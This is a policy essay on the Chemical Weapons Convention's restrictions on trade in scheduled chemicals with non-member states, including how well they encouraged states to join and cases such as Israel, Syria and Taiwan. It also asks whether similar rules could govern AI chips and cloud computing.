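# Refusing to sell to non-members: the Chemical Weapons Convention's trade rules as a model for AI chips and cloud computing

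## What the chemical weapons treaty forbids its members to sell to outsiders

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), 193 states have given up chemical weapons. The treaty opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993 and came into force on 29 April 1997. A member may not develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and it must destroy any it has and the plants that made them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the treaty. It has a Conference of all members, an Executive Council of 41 members, and a Technical Secretariat whose inspectors visit military sites and civilian chemical plants.

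The treaty also bars members from selling the more dangerous chemicals on its lists to non-member states. Members may sell the other listed chemicals to these states only if the buyer's government gives a written promise. Several proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) would apply similar rules to advanced computer chips, and some would extend them to rented computing power. The chemical rules are narrower than "no trade with non-members" suggests, and how well the idea would work for AI depends a good deal on their details.

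### The three schedules

Many poisons are also useful products. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War, and factories now make plastics from it. The treaty therefore leaves members free to make, use and trade toxic chemicals for industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful purposes. Its three lists, called schedules, determine which chemicals the OPCW monitors and how closely. The OPCW's edition of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* expressly states that the schedules do not define chemical weapons. A chemical on none of them therefore still counts as a weapon if someone loads it into a shell.

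Schedule 1 covers chemicals, such as the nerve agent sarin, that have a high potential for use as weapons and little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Textile makers use one of these, thiodiglycol, in dyeing, and weapon makers have used it to produce mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals, such as phosgene, that pose some risk but that industry may make in bulk.

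The lists have hardly changed. *Chemical Weapons Convention*, an overview that Rautenbach and Kumar prepared for the OPCW, points out that members first added chemicals to them in 2019. Members could have revised the lists far more often, because a change does not need a full treaty amendment. It passes if the Executive Council recommends it and no member objects within 90 days, and it normally takes effect 180 days later. If a member objects, the matter goes to the Conference.

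### Who may buy what

The trade rules sit in the Verification Annex, the long technical appendix that forms part of the treaty.

Members may transfer sarin and the other Schedule 1 chemicals only to other members, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes (such as work on gas masks and antidotes). To keep members from getting around this ban, the treaty also forbids them to produce, keep or use Schedule 1 chemicals on a non-member's territory. The type and quantity must fit the purpose. No member may hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total for these purposes at any time, or acquire more than one tonne in a year, whether it makes them or buys them. Both governments must notify the Secretariat at least 30 days before a shipment, and the recipient may not pass the chemical on to a third state, even if that state is a member. Early in the following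 year, each side declares what it sent or received, with the quantity, the recipient and the purpose. In 1999 the members relaxed the notice period for saxitoxin, a natural poison used in medical diagnosis, so that transfers of 5 milligrams or less require notice only at the time of shipment.

Schedule 2 chemicals "shall only be transferred to or received from States Parties", meaning the treaty's members. Members can trade them with each other in any quantity and without advance notice. The rule covers purchases as well as sales, so a textile mill in a member state may not buy thiodiglycol made in a non-member state. A non-member's chemical industry therefore loses both its suppliers and its customers in member states for these chemicals.

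The ban on selling Schedule 2 chemicals to outsiders took effect for all remaining non-members on 29 April 2000, three years after the treaty entered into force. Until then, members could sell them these chemicals if the buyer's government supplied an end-use certificate, a written statement of what the goods are for and who will use them. The delay presumably gave governments time to join and companies time to find other partners.

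Schedule 3 chemicals never moved beyond the certificate. A member may sell phosgene to a non-member, but it must take "the necessary measures" to ensure that the buyer uses it only for purposes the treaty allows. At the least it must obtain from the recipient state a certificate stating:

- that the chemicals will serve only purposes that the treaty does not prohibit;
- that the recipient will not transfer them again;
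- their types and quantities;
- their end use or uses;
- the names and addresses of the end users.

In the end-use certificate, a government that has not accepted the treaty promises to respect it for one consignment. The OPCW has no right to check this by inspection, because its inspection powers cover only places under the jurisdiction or control of members, so the selling state has to find out for itself if the promise is false. The treaty requires no certificate when a member buys phosgene from a non-member, though the member must still report the import.

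### The exemptions, and a review that never produced a ban

The members narrowed the Schedule 2 ban eighteen days after it took effect. Read literally, it had covered trace impurities and retail goods. The OPCW's *Implementation of Restrictions on Transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2000), numbered C-V/DEC.16, exempts products with 1 percent or less of a toxic chemical from part A of Schedule 2. For the precursors (ingredients) in part B, which include thiodiglycol, the limit is 10 percent. Consumer goods in retail or individual packaging are exempt whatever they contain. So a member may export a dyeing preparation with 8 percent thiodiglycol to a non-member without a certificate under the treaty, but may not export one with 12 percent at all. The members recorded a wish to keep "possible security aspects" of the exempt products under review.

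A year later they did much the same for Schedule 3. The OPCW's *Provisions on Transfers of Schedule 3 Chemicals to States Not Party* (2001) drops the certificate requirement for products containing 30 percent or less of a Schedule 3 chemical and for packaged consumer goods, but lets members set stricter rules. According to its preamble, measures on such trade help prevent proliferation and promote universal membership, but that claim needs separate evidence.

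The negotiators had left open whether certificates would be enough. The Conference had to consider by 29 April 2002, five years after the treaty entered into force, whether Schedule 3 sales to outsiders needed "other measures". In May 2001 it handed the question to the Executive Council and asked for a report within about a year. The Council approved a decision on such transfers on 8 November 2006, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Executive Council on the Performance of Its Activities* (2007). But the OPCW's *Report of the Third Special Session of the Conference* (2013) describes the subject as still under consideration and encourages the Council to keep working on it. Rautenbach and Kumar's overview, from 2023 or later, still describes Schedule 3 sales to non-members as lawful with a certificate.

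The members had an open invitation to tighten the rule but did not turn it into a ban. This may be because industry makes these chemicals in bulk, and because there was little trade left to forbid, with only eight states still outside the treaty by 2013.

### Two orders, four shipments

The treaty binds governments, which apply it to companies through national law. The American rules are in *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC or Convention)*, a section of the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), cited here as of June 2026. Suppose two buyers each order pure thiodiglycol and pure phosgene from an American supplier. One buyer is in Brazil, which is a member, and the other is in Israel, which signed the treaty but never ratified it.

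The treaty does not require a licence or a certificate for the thiodiglycol going to Brazil. The shipment may still need a licence because the United States controls many weapon ingredients under separate rules, an overlap that has caused friction among members. After the sale, the United States includes the shipment in its annual total of exports to Brazil, and Brazil includes it in its imports. The treaty has no special clause to stop the Brazilian buyer from reselling a Schedule 2 chemical, and needs none because Brazil is under the same ban on sales to outsiders.

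An exporter needs a licence to sell thiodiglycol to Israel, and under the regulations the government will generally deny the application, so in practice the sale does not go ahead.

The treaty again lets members sell phosgene freely to Brazil. For the Israeli phosgene order, the buyer must first get a certificate from its own government. *Chemical Weapons Convention Requirements* (2011), the rulebook of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export licensing office, lists an office in Israel's Ministry of Industry and Trade as the issuer at that time. The buyer passes the certificate to the American exporter, who must have it before the goods leave. Under the 2011 rules, the exporter then had seven days after the export to send the Bureau a copy. One certificate could cover several shipments to the same buyer, up to the total quantity stated on it. Without a certificate, the exporter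 needs a licence, which the American government will generally refuse.

The American certificate requires slightly more than the treaty does. The treaty's wording bars the chemicals from being "re-transferred", while the American wording rules out any other end user or end use, which would seem to cover a resale inside Israel as well. If the Israeli firm wanted to resell the phosgene to another non-member, American law would require a new licence, which officials would generally deny.

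If a Brazilian buyer resold American phosgene to a non-member, the United States would not require a licence or certificate for treaty purposes, but would leave that check to Brazil. This is reasonable, since otherwise every supplier would have to police every other member's exports, but it means that how well the rule works depends on the law in the last member state the chemical passes through.

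### How many members have the rules in their own law

Many members have not fully enacted the laws that the treaty requires. According to the OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2024), on 31 July 2024 the laws of 135 members fully provided for reporting transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals, compared with 132 for Schedule 2 and 133 for Schedule 3. Each figure is about 70 percent of the membership. Progress is slow, with the Schedule 1 count rising from 129 in July 2022 (OPCW 2022) to 133 a year later (OPCW 2024).

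For a ban on sales to outsiders, national prohibitions matter more than reporting. In July 2024, 138 members (72 percent) fully forbade their companies and citizens to break the rules on scheduled chemicals, including the Schedule 2 ban and the Schedule 3 certificate requirement. Another 12 did so in part. In the other 43, by the OPCW's count, a trader who shipped thiodiglycol to a non-member would break no national law made to enforce these rules. Twenty-nine members had no implementing legislation at all, although nearly every member had named a national authority to deal with the OPCW.

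Weighted by trade, coverage must be far higher than 72 percent. The OPCW's country table shows complete entries for China, France, Germany, India and Italy, and the blank rows belong to states such as Benin, Chad, Eritrea and Haiti, which are not major suppliers of phosgene. But a dealer needs only an address and can operate from a country with no chemical industry, and such a country has little reason to pass a chemicals law quickly.

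The OPCW's main check on all this is arithmetic. Members declare each year how much of each Schedule 2 and 3 chemical they exported and imported, country by country, and the Secretariat compares the seller's figure with the buyer's. Very often the two do not match. Rautenbach and Kumar call the mismatches a long-standing issue, without putting a size on them, and most of the causes that they list are dull:

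- national law gives officials no power to collect the data;
- traders and customs officers do not know the rules;
- states count mixtures differently;
- states disagree on what "import" and "export" mean;
- goods leave in December and arrive in January;
- someone makes a clerical error or confuses the units of weight.

When the Secretariat finds a mismatch, it writes to both governments and asks them to compare their records. In 2008 the Conference tried to remove one cause of mismatches by defining import and export as the physical movement of chemicals into or out of a member's territory, excluding goods in transit. This definition applies only to declarations. Five years later the OPCW noted that mismatches continued.

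Comparing the exporter's declaration with the importer's is a poor way to detect diversion, because innocent errors are so common and a diverted shipment can look the same as a confusion between kilograms and tonnes. The Secretariat cannot make this comparison for sales to non-members, because they file no declarations.

### Article XI: freer trade inside the fence

The treaty balances its restrictions on trade with outsiders with commitments among members, set out in Article XI, on economic and technological development. Members must carry out the treaty without hampering one another's economic or technological development, or their cooperation in peaceful chemistry. They have the right to research, produce, acquire, transfer and use chemicals. They also agree to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of chemicals, equipment and scientific information for permitted purposes, and each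 has the right to take part in it.

Members also agree not to maintain restrictions among themselves that are "incompatible with the obligations undertaken under this Convention" and that would impede trade in chemistry for peaceful purposes. They may not use the treaty as grounds for measures it does not provide for or permit. Each member also agrees to review its existing rules on chemical trade and make them consistent with the treaty's purpose.

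This language is much weaker than the ban on Schedule 2 sales. A shipment of thiodiglycol to a non-member is easy to identify, but Article XI sets no quantity or deadline for "facilitating" exchange, so whether a member has done enough is a matter of opinion. A government can also defend a licence requirement against the ban on restrictions by arguing that it serves the treaty and so is not "incompatible" with it. Members have quarrelled over this point, chiefly about the export controls that a group of supplier states kept in place. In 2011 the Conference adopted a decision on "components of an agreed framework" for the full implementation of Article XI, and in 2013 it was still calling for more cooperation. Joining therefore doesn't guarantee a state free trade in chemicals. The only certain gains are exemption from the treaty's own ban and certificate requirements, and a legal argument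 against other countries' restrictions.

### Chips, cloud access and export controls

Advanced AI chips, of which Nvidia's data-center chips are the best known, are processors powerful enough to train or run the largest AI models. AI companies install them by the thousand in data centers. An export control is a national law that forbids sending certain goods or technology abroad, or requires a licence for it. The American rule on phosgene is one, but a government can also impose export controls without a treaty, against any country it chooses, whereas the CWC's trade rules depend on whether the buyer's state has joined. Chips fit the chemical model in at least one respect, since they are objects that pass through customs. Cloud access fits it badly, because the customer uses chips in someone else's data center over a network, without owning or importing them. The definition of an export that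 the OPCW's members adopted in 2008 for their declarations requires a physical movement out of a territory, and when a company rents chips located in another country, they do not move.

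## Whether the trade rules brought countries into the treaty

President George H. W. Bush proposed the restrictions on trade with non-members in 1991, while governments were still negotiating the treaty. Feakes's 2008 article *Getting Down to the Hard Cases* quotes Bush's aim as "tangible benefits" for states that joined and "significant penalties" for those that did not. By August 2025 only Israel, Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan were still outside, according to the OPCW's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan for the Universality* (2025). Most countries might have joined anyway, so near-universal membership does not show that the penalties worked. They worked only if some governments joined, or joined sooner, to avoid losing sales or supplies.

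### The American ratification of 1997

The United States is the best place to look for a government that the trade rules brought into the treaty, because it argued about lost sales in public. It signed in January 1993, but ratification needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and by late April 1997 the Senate had still not voted. The treaty was going to enter into force on 29 April whether or not the United States had ratified it, and as a non-member the country would be subject to the trade penalties it had proposed.

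The chemical industry wanted the United States to join the treaty. In 1996 the heads of 53 large chemical companies wrote that they stood to lose "hundreds of millions of dollars in overseas sales" if it stayed out. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade body, and two other trade groups lobbied for ratification. In the Senate debate of 23 April (Congressional Record, 1997), a senator from Massachusetts put the loss at $600 million a year, an estimate that many in the industry shared. That was about 1 percent of American chemical exports, which were then worth about $60 billion a year.

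The treaty's own rules account for only part of such a loss. American exporters would have faced almost no legal barrier for the first three years, and after that only a barrier on Schedule 2 chemicals. American firms that bought scheduled chemicals abroad would have needed end-use certificates from Washington, but this paperwork would not have lost them sales. Much of the $600 million presumably depended on how foreign customers would react. The same senator predicted that buyers would see American companies as unreliable and associate them with the spread of chemical weapons. That prediction may have been sound, but it concerns the companies' reputation more than the trade ban.

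James Inhofe of Oklahoma, who spoke next and opposed the treaty, did not dispute the figure. He objected that the manufacturers' association represented 192 large companies, while the treaty would affect between 3,000 and 8,000, about half of them in chemicals. He suggested that strict requirements might even suit the large firms, because small competitors would find them harder to bear. In *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Moore (1997) added a Commerce Department estimate of 2.9 to 9 hours of paperwork for each chemical a business handled.

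Supporters replied that the treaty would affect about 2,000 facilities, of which 1,800 would only fill in short forms and the other 200 would probably receive inspectors. The National Federation of Independent Business, the small-business lobby, had worried about the reporting rules in September 1996. By February 1997 it no longer expected the treaty to affect its members, as a supporter reminded the Senate in the Congressional Record.

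The opponents did better when they argued that the trade provisions threatened security. Dick Cheney, a former defense secretary, wrote to the Senate that Article XI, which promises freer chemical trade among members, and Article X, on sharing protective equipment, would greatly speed the spread of chemical weapons. He gave Iran as an example of a country that would benefit. So a provision meant to attract developing countries also gave American conservatives a reason to vote against the treaty.

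How much did lost exports matter to the senators who decided the vote? Moore counted 10 or 12 undecided, most of them conservative Republicans, and rated the treaty's chances at no better than even. From conversations with undecided senators Moore drew up a list of their reasons for not opposing it:

- their constituents did not care about the treaty;
- they had more pressing business than foreign policy;
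- it would do no harm and might do some good;
- they wanted the arms control lobby off their backs;
- ratifying treaties was part of the Senate's job;
- critics would accuse them of favouring poison gas.

Moore's reasons do not include lost exports. This omission is weak evidence, because Moore was campaigning against the treaty and had a strong motive to choose reasons that sounded feeble. But Bob Dole's change of mind also suggests that lost exports were not a main reason for supporting the treaty. Dole, the Republican candidate for president in 1996, had set three tests that September, none of which concerned sales: American intelligence must be able to detect violations, stocks must fall to zero, and the treaty must be truly global. On the day of the debate, Dole came out in favour, satisfied by 28 conditions that both parties had agreed to attach.

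Supporters relied at least as much on the argument that a country outside the treaty on 29 April would have no seat on the OPCW's Executive Council and no vote on its first decisions. They also expected Russia to follow if the United States ratified, because it would not want to leave the new organisation to the Americans. Vil Mirzayanov, the scientist who had exposed the Soviet chemical weapons programme, made the same argument in a letter to a senator. Former presidents Ford, Carter and Bush and the country's military leaders backed the treaty, although four former defense secretaries opposed it. The United States ratified on 25 April, and Russia followed on 5 November.

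The trade argument probably mattered most through its effect on lobbying. Chemical industry leaders asked the Senate to approve the treaty even though it would send foreign inspectors into private chemical plants, a step Moore called unprecedented in arms control. Their support deprived opponents of their most useful ally. The trade rules were only part of the reason for that support, since the industry had also helped to develop the treaty and had its reputation to protect.

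### The membership curve

If the trade rules led countries to join the treaty, the effect might be visible in the dates they joined. Keith Wilson, an OPCW official, gives year-end totals of member countries up to 2004 in a chapter of Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006). The Arms Control Association, an American research group, lists ratification dates from which the later totals can be counted.

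| Year | States that joined | Members at year end |
|---|---|---|
| 1997, after entry into force with 87 | 18 | 105 |
| 1998 | 16 | 121 |
| 1999 | 8 | 129 |
| 2000 | 12 | 141 |
| 2001 | 4 | 145 |
| 2002 | 3 | 148 |
| 2003 | 10 | 158 |
| 2004 | 9 | 167 |
| 2005 | 8 | 175 |
| 2006 | 6 | 181 |
| 2007 | 2 | 183 |

Feakes describes the same rise by counting the states outside the treaty, whose number fell from 40 in 2003 to 12 in 2007. Ten more states joined between 2008 and 2018, the last of them Palestine, and membership has stood at 193 since.

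The largest rush to join came before the table begins. Membership rose from 67 at the end of 1996 to 87 on 29 April 1997, and 17 of those 20 new members, including China, South Korea and the United States, ratified in the last three weeks. The ban on Schedule 2 trade would not take effect for another three years, so it can hardly explain the rush. States that ratified by 28 April became original members and could take part in the OPCW's decisions from its first day.

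The ban itself took effect on 29 April 2000. In the three years before that date 48 states joined the treaty, and in the three years after it only 16 did. Fewer states were left to join by then, but the share of them that joined also fell. Taking 194 states as eligible throughout, about 45 percent of those outside the treaty joined in the three years before the ban, and about 27 percent of those remaining joined in the three years after. The share rose to 63 percent over the following three years, from April 2003, so recruitment was slowest in the period just after the ban took effect.

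Six states deposited papers to join the treaty shortly before the ban, between 14 February and 20 April 2000: Eritrea, Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Colombia, Malaysia and Yugoslavia. No state had done so since 10 December 1999. The deadline may have prompted some of them, but membership begins 30 days after a state deposits its papers, so Colombia became a member six days too late, and Malaysia and Yugoslavia three weeks too late. Governments rushing to protect their chemical trade would presumably have made sure to join in time.

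Trade may still have mattered. Governments had known about the ban since they finished negotiating the treaty in 1992, and a penalty announced that far ahead should have most of its influence before it takes effect. Countries with chemical trade to lose would join early, and those still outside by 2000 would have little to lose or stronger reasons to stay out. Membership growth would then slow after the ban even if the threat had worked perfectly. It would also slow if the threat had done nothing and the willing states had simply joined first, so the dates alone can't show whether the threat worked.

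The recovery after 2003 has a more visible cause, a recruitment campaign that the members' first review conference called for in May of that year. The Executive Council adopted an action plan on 24 October. *Achieving Effective Action on Universality and National Implementation* (Spence, 2005) reports that the OPCW then put one senior official in charge, asked members to name contact persons in each region, held workshops in Ethiopia, Malta and Fiji, and sent staff to individual capitals to help with the paperwork. Wilson counts 17 such visits between 2003 and 2005. Nine of the states visited had joined by mid-2005, and the other eight were preparing to. The OPCW chose to visit the states that seemed most receptive, so some of the nine might have joined anyway.

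The plan doesn't explain the high number of new members in 2003 either, because nine of that year's ten had deposited their papers before the Council adopted it. Earlier outreach may explain some of them. Spence notes that the OPCW had already been active that year, and that uncertain funding had reduced its outreach in 2001 and 2002. Those two years were also the slowest for recruitment since the treaty took effect. Recruitment thus followed the OPCW's effort more closely than it followed the trade ban, though other things changed as well. In April 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 required every state to pass laws against the spread of chemical weapons, so a government could no longer avoid that work by staying outside the treaty.

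The reasons that states gave for their delay are also evidence against trade as the main driver of membership in these years. According to Spence's summary of a paper that the OPCW's staff wrote for the 2003 conference, most of the obstacles were administrative. Small states lacked money and officials, or found the parliamentary steps too difficult. African governments had AIDS, drought, poverty and debt to deal with, and armed conflict was an obstacle in several regions. Such governments may not know that a ban on thiodiglycol exists. The same paper did recommend enforcing the trade restrictions, as one of six ways to encourage membership. Wilson thought that the restrictions could persuade states to join sooner, since some of the listed chemicals matter for development.

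Other weapons treaties have grown without penalties of this kind. The 1997 convention against anti-personnel mines has no rule against ordinary trade with outsiders, yet it had 145 members by the middle of 2005, less than eight years after it opened for signature. The CWC had 141 after about eight years. The Biological Weapons Convention, which also lacks such a rule, grew much more slowly, reaching 153 members after three decades. But it also had no inspectors and no organisation to recruit members, so its slower growth cannot be attributed to the lack of a trade rule. The CWC does include the United States, Russia, China and India, which all stayed out of the mine convention, and the trade rules may have helped persuade countries with large chemical industries to join.

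### The states that stayed out

Israel is the clearest test, because its government considered the trade penalty and accepted it. Israel signed the treaty on the day it opened and took an active part in the preparatory meetings. In 1997, after a long internal debate, the government considered ratifying without waiting for its neighbours. Feakes reports that it decided against this despite the damage the trade restrictions might do to Israeli chemical companies. Security concerns dominated. Israel wanted normal relations with its neighbours and arms control it could verify, and the Arab states that worried it most had not signed. It also appears to have feared that another member would demand a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspect site) at one of its nuclear facilities.

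The ban on Schedule 2 trade has applied to Israel since April 2000, and Israel still has not joined the treaty. It does engage with the OPCW. Six Israeli representatives registered as observers for the annual conference in November 2024, where Israel's ambassador gave a speech. The penalty was arguably mild, since it left Schedule 3 sales open and exempted many mixtures and consumer goods. Feakes proposed in 2008 that members should openly consider banning Schedule 3 sales as well, to encourage Israel to join, but they never adopted such a ban. Israel's refusal therefore shows that a government could tolerate this penalty, but not whether a harsher one would have persuaded it to join.

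Egypt had taken part in the negotiations, and other governments widely expected it to join. But it refused to sign in 1993 and became the most vocal advocate of the position that no Arab state should give up chemical weapons while Israel kept nuclear weapons. For a time it also kept the Organisation of African Unity from calling on all states to join. Many Arab states originally shared Egypt's position, but by early 2008 the only Arab League members still outside the treaty were Egypt, Syria, Lebanon, Somalia and Iraq. Egypt still maintains its objection, which access to Schedule 2 chemicals does not address because the objection is about Israel's weapons.

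As of August 2025, North Korea had never formally answered the OPCW's approaches. When Sweden raised membership on behalf of the European Union in late 2003, North Korea answered that it supported the treaty's aims but would not join in the current circumstances. Wilson thought that it feared misuse of challenge inspections. South Sudan, the fourth state outside the treaty, became independent only in 2011 and seems to be another case of unfinished paperwork. By its government's account, it had almost completed the process of joining in December 2017, but it still has not joined.

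Syria stayed out of the treaty alongside Egypt until 2013, when it joined within weeks of a sarin attack that killed large numbers of people near Damascus in August. The United States threatened air strikes after the attack, and Syria deposited its accession papers on 14 September as part of an arrangement between Washington and Moscow to remove its chemical weapons. The Schedule 2 ban had been in force for more than thirteen years without bringing Syria in. Syria joined under duress and proved a poor member, and the OPCW later suspended its voting rights over the use of chemical weapons. The OPCW restored those rights only in July 2026, after the fall of the Assad government, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

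Two other difficult cases, Iraq and Libya, ended similarly. Iraq refused to sign under Saddam Hussein and joined in 2009 under the government that followed the American invasion. Libya joined in January 2004, weeks after publicly renouncing its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in a deal with Washington and London. Libya did care about sanctions and trade, but the restrictions that concerned it were far broader than a ban on a few dozen chemicals. The European Union also tried to use broader trade ties with Syria. In 2004 it negotiated an association agreement that committed both sides to steps towards joining non-proliferation treaties, but by 2008 it had still not ratified the agreement, for political reasons. It is therefore unknown whether access to the European market would have brought Syria into the treaty when the chemical trade rules had not.

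### Whom the economic provisions could persuade

Zanders and French (1999) offered an explanation for this pattern in *Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, before the ban took effect. They argue that the treaty's economic provisions (Article XI's promise of cooperation and the trade restrictions) matter a great deal to some states and not at all to others, depending on how each state sees its security.

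They start from the premise that rivals can most easily give up a weapon when each holds it for the same purpose, a condition they call functional equivalence. The United States and the Soviet Union met this condition in the 1970s and 1980s, when each kept chemical weapons mainly to deter the other from using them. Each could then destroy its stock without weakening its defences, provided the other did the same. India and Pakistan created a similar balance on paper in 1992, when both pledged not to have chemical weapons, and both later joined the treaty.

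The Middle East had no such balance. Several Arab governments wanted chemical weapons to offset Israel's nuclear weapons, while Israel saw its nuclear weapons as a last resort against annihilation by any means. Trading away one chemical stockpile for another would not have resolved either side's security concerns. Zanders and French conclude that the incentives of Article XI are "irrelevant" where a government believes its survival is at stake. Anyone copying the rules for AI could face the same problem, because a government that believes its survival depends on advanced AI would judge a ban on chip sales much as Israel judged the ban on Schedule 2 chemicals.

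Some states, at the other extreme, have no chemical weapons and do not fear anyone else's. The treaty does not make them safer, but it requires them to pay fees, file declarations and pass new laws. They need another reason to join, and for many developing countries Article XI "may be the sole reason". Several African governments made the same point in the talks that prepared the OPCW. Cameroon and Kenya, which had stressed the link between the treaty and their economic development, were among the original members.

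But the promise of trade is worth little to a country with no chemical industry. Zanders and French thought that the costs of membership could easily exceed the economic gains for Angola and Mozambique, and they observed that the Pacific atoll states outside the treaty had no relevant industry. They still expected Angola and Mozambique to join before long, because both supported the treaty's aims. Mozambique joined in 2000, but Angola didn't join until 2015. Tuvalu joined in 2004, and access to chemicals was surely not the reason. The OPCW's visits and legal help explain why states like these joined better than the trade ban does.

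The trade rules were most likely to influence countries that had a chemical trade to protect and were some distance from the worst conflicts. Zanders and French name Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia and South Africa. According to an account of African ratifications that they cite, these four were Africa's main importers and only exporters of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. By joining, they avoided the coming embargo on non-members. The three North African states defied the Arab League by joining, since it had urged its members to stay out until Israel made concessions on other issues. The six Gulf monarchies also defied the League, but they relied on outside powers for their defence and valued the treaty's promise of help against a chemical attack, so it is harder to tell how much the trade rules influenced them.

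The dates fit this account. Algeria, South Africa and Morocco ratified in 1995 and Tunisia in April 1997, all before the treaty took effect and at least three years before the ban, as one would expect of governments acting on a threat announced in advance. But Zanders and French infer this motive from the countries' interests. They cite no record of the Moroccan or Algerian cabinet weighing lost chemical sales. South Africa also had another obvious reason to join, since its new democratic government was dismantling the old regime's weapons programmes.

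## Taiwan: a chip-making economy that cannot join

The four states that the OPCW counts as non-members could join whenever they chose. Taiwan, which the OPCW does not count as a state, has tried and failed to find a way to join. Suppliers nevertheless treat it as a non-member, so a penalty meant to persuade governments to join falls on one that already supports the treaty. The damage was small for chemicals but would be much larger for chips, because Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones.

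### Why Taiwan counts as a non-member

Taiwan cannot join the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) because only states may join, and the UN does not treat Taiwan as a state. China considers the island part of its territory, although Taiwan has had its own government since 1949. In 1971 the UN General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing. The UN Secretary-General, who receives the papers for joining the CWC, follows the General Assembly on what counts as a state and so would not accept papers from Taipei. *Global Non-Proliferation and the Taiwan Dilemma* (Kassenova, 2012) gives the usual explanation, that Taiwan cannot be a party because it is not in the UN. This is nearly right, but the CWC does not require UN membership. The Holy See, Niue and the Cook Islands are not UN members, and all three appear on the list of CWC members in *Part 745*, the US Bureau of Industry and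 Security's chemical rules, as of June 2026.

Taiwan cannot join the Chemical Weapons Convention even if it follows the treaty's rules. Its defence ministry said in December 1998 that it would follow them, according to *Chemical Weapons*, a page by the Federation of American Scientists. The page also mentions persistent reports of a Taiwanese chemical weapons programme, which the ministry denied. If Taiwan were a member, another member could demand a challenge inspection to test the denial.

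As of 2011, China's membership apparently did not extend the treaty to Taiwan in practice. That year, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that it would "actively seek a proper solution" for applying the treaty there under the One-China Principle (Beijing's position that there is one China and Taiwan belongs to it). The American rules include Macau in China for the treaty's purposes, but they do not extend this to Taiwan. In 2001, however, a manager at the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade body, told a visiting Taiwanese delegation that some OPCW staff thought China's membership covered the island. The conversation appears in Chen (陳, 2001), *赴美加考察CWC列管丙類化學物質貿易管理制度報告*, a trip report by an official of Taiwan's Board of Foreign Trade.

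### Buying listed chemicals as an outsider

From April 2000, the ban on Schedule 2 sales applied to Taiwan, as it did to Israel. Taiwanese companies used these chemicals in medicines, pesticides and dyes, but a survey that Chen cites found only a handful of importers in 1998. They used about NT$2 million (roughly US$60,000) worth of the chemicals a year to make goods worth less than NT$20 million. Before the ban began, American officials offered to help US companies transfer the production technology to Taiwan, but Taiwanese companies showed little interest because the home market was too small to justify a plant. The United States required a licence to export such technology to non-members but exempted Taiwan and Israel, so American companies could still share the technology for making Schedule 2 chemicals with Taiwanese companies after sales of the chemicals were banned.

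Schedule 3 chemicals mattered far more, because Taiwan imported them in large quantities for its electronics and semiconductor plants and for its drug, pesticide and textile makers. One example is phosphorus oxychloride, which chip makers have used to add phosphorus to silicon.

Members could keep selling these chemicals to Taiwan with an end-use certificate, and a Taiwanese government bureau was issuing certificates by mid-1998. From July 1999 the Board of Foreign Trade handled most importers, while separate offices served companies in the export processing zones and in the Hsinchu science park, the centre of the chip industry. A manufacturer had to submit its factory registration, a report on how it would use the chemical, and the reaction equation or a detailed description of the process. BIS still lists all three offices as authorised to certify end use. Its rules require a certificate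 from "the government of the importing destination", which allows American officials to accept Taiwan's certificates without ruling on whether Taiwan is a state.

Taiwan was worried about a possible ban on Schedule 3 sales, which the treaty's members were due to consider in 2002. Its officials went to Washington in 1998, to Switzerland, Germany and the Netherlands in 2000, and to Washington and Ottawa in late 2001. On the last trip they asked that certificates remain enough for Schedule 3 sales and again be enough for Schedule 2, and that Taiwan be treated as a member for trade in both.

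The request came at a bad time. According to the American Chemistry Council, the OPCW's director-general had said after the attacks of 11 September that a ban on Schedule 3 sales to non-members would be the best precaution against terrorism. But the council told the delegation that neither it nor the American government thought a ban necessary, and Canadian officials doubted that one would work. The American government asked Taiwan for trade figures to help it decide its position. The ban was never adopted, and the cost of cutting off customers like Taiwan may have been one reason.

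### Ways in without membership

Nuclear inspections are the best precedent for including Taiwan. Taiwan ratified the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 and lost its standing as a party after Beijing took over the UN seat. The United States had run safeguards in Taiwan since 1955, checking that nobody diverted civilian nuclear material to weapons. An agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) transferred this work to the agency. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2013) dates the agreement to 1971, and the IAEA published it in March 1972 as INFCIRC/158.

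The agreement survived Washington's switch of recognition to Beijing in 1979. In 1998 Taiwan took on further duties in line with the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access (Kassenova, 2011, *A ‘Black Hole’ in the Global Nonproliferation Regime*). Taiwan accepts the inspections without the benefits of membership. For example, it cannot use the IAEA's database of trafficking incidents or add cases to it (Hanham, Dill and colleagues, 2017, *Taiwan’s Export Control System*).

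Taiwan did not need anyone's agreement to adopt export controls. In 1998 it copied the control lists of four informal supplier groups into its own law, though it cannot join the groups. One of them is the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological materials. In 2004 Taiwan added a "catch-all" rule for unlisted goods that a buyer might use for weapons of mass destruction.

Taiwan's enforcement has been less impressive than its control lists. In 2006 and 2007 a Taiwanese trading company made 14 shipments of computers to North Korea for its missile and nuclear programmes, and those responsible received minimum suspended sentences. American officials complained in a cable, reported in the Taipei Times (January 2011), that only a few senior Taiwanese officials truly understood export controls. Exclusion is part of the problem, because members of the supplier groups tell each other about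 suspicious buyers and refused licences, while Taiwan has to rely largely on its own intelligence services. Taiwanese officials told Hanham and colleagues that being shut out also makes it harder to win over companies, and many small firms believe that mainland China will sell whatever they refuse to. Even so, Hanham and colleagues judged the system strong and modern overall.

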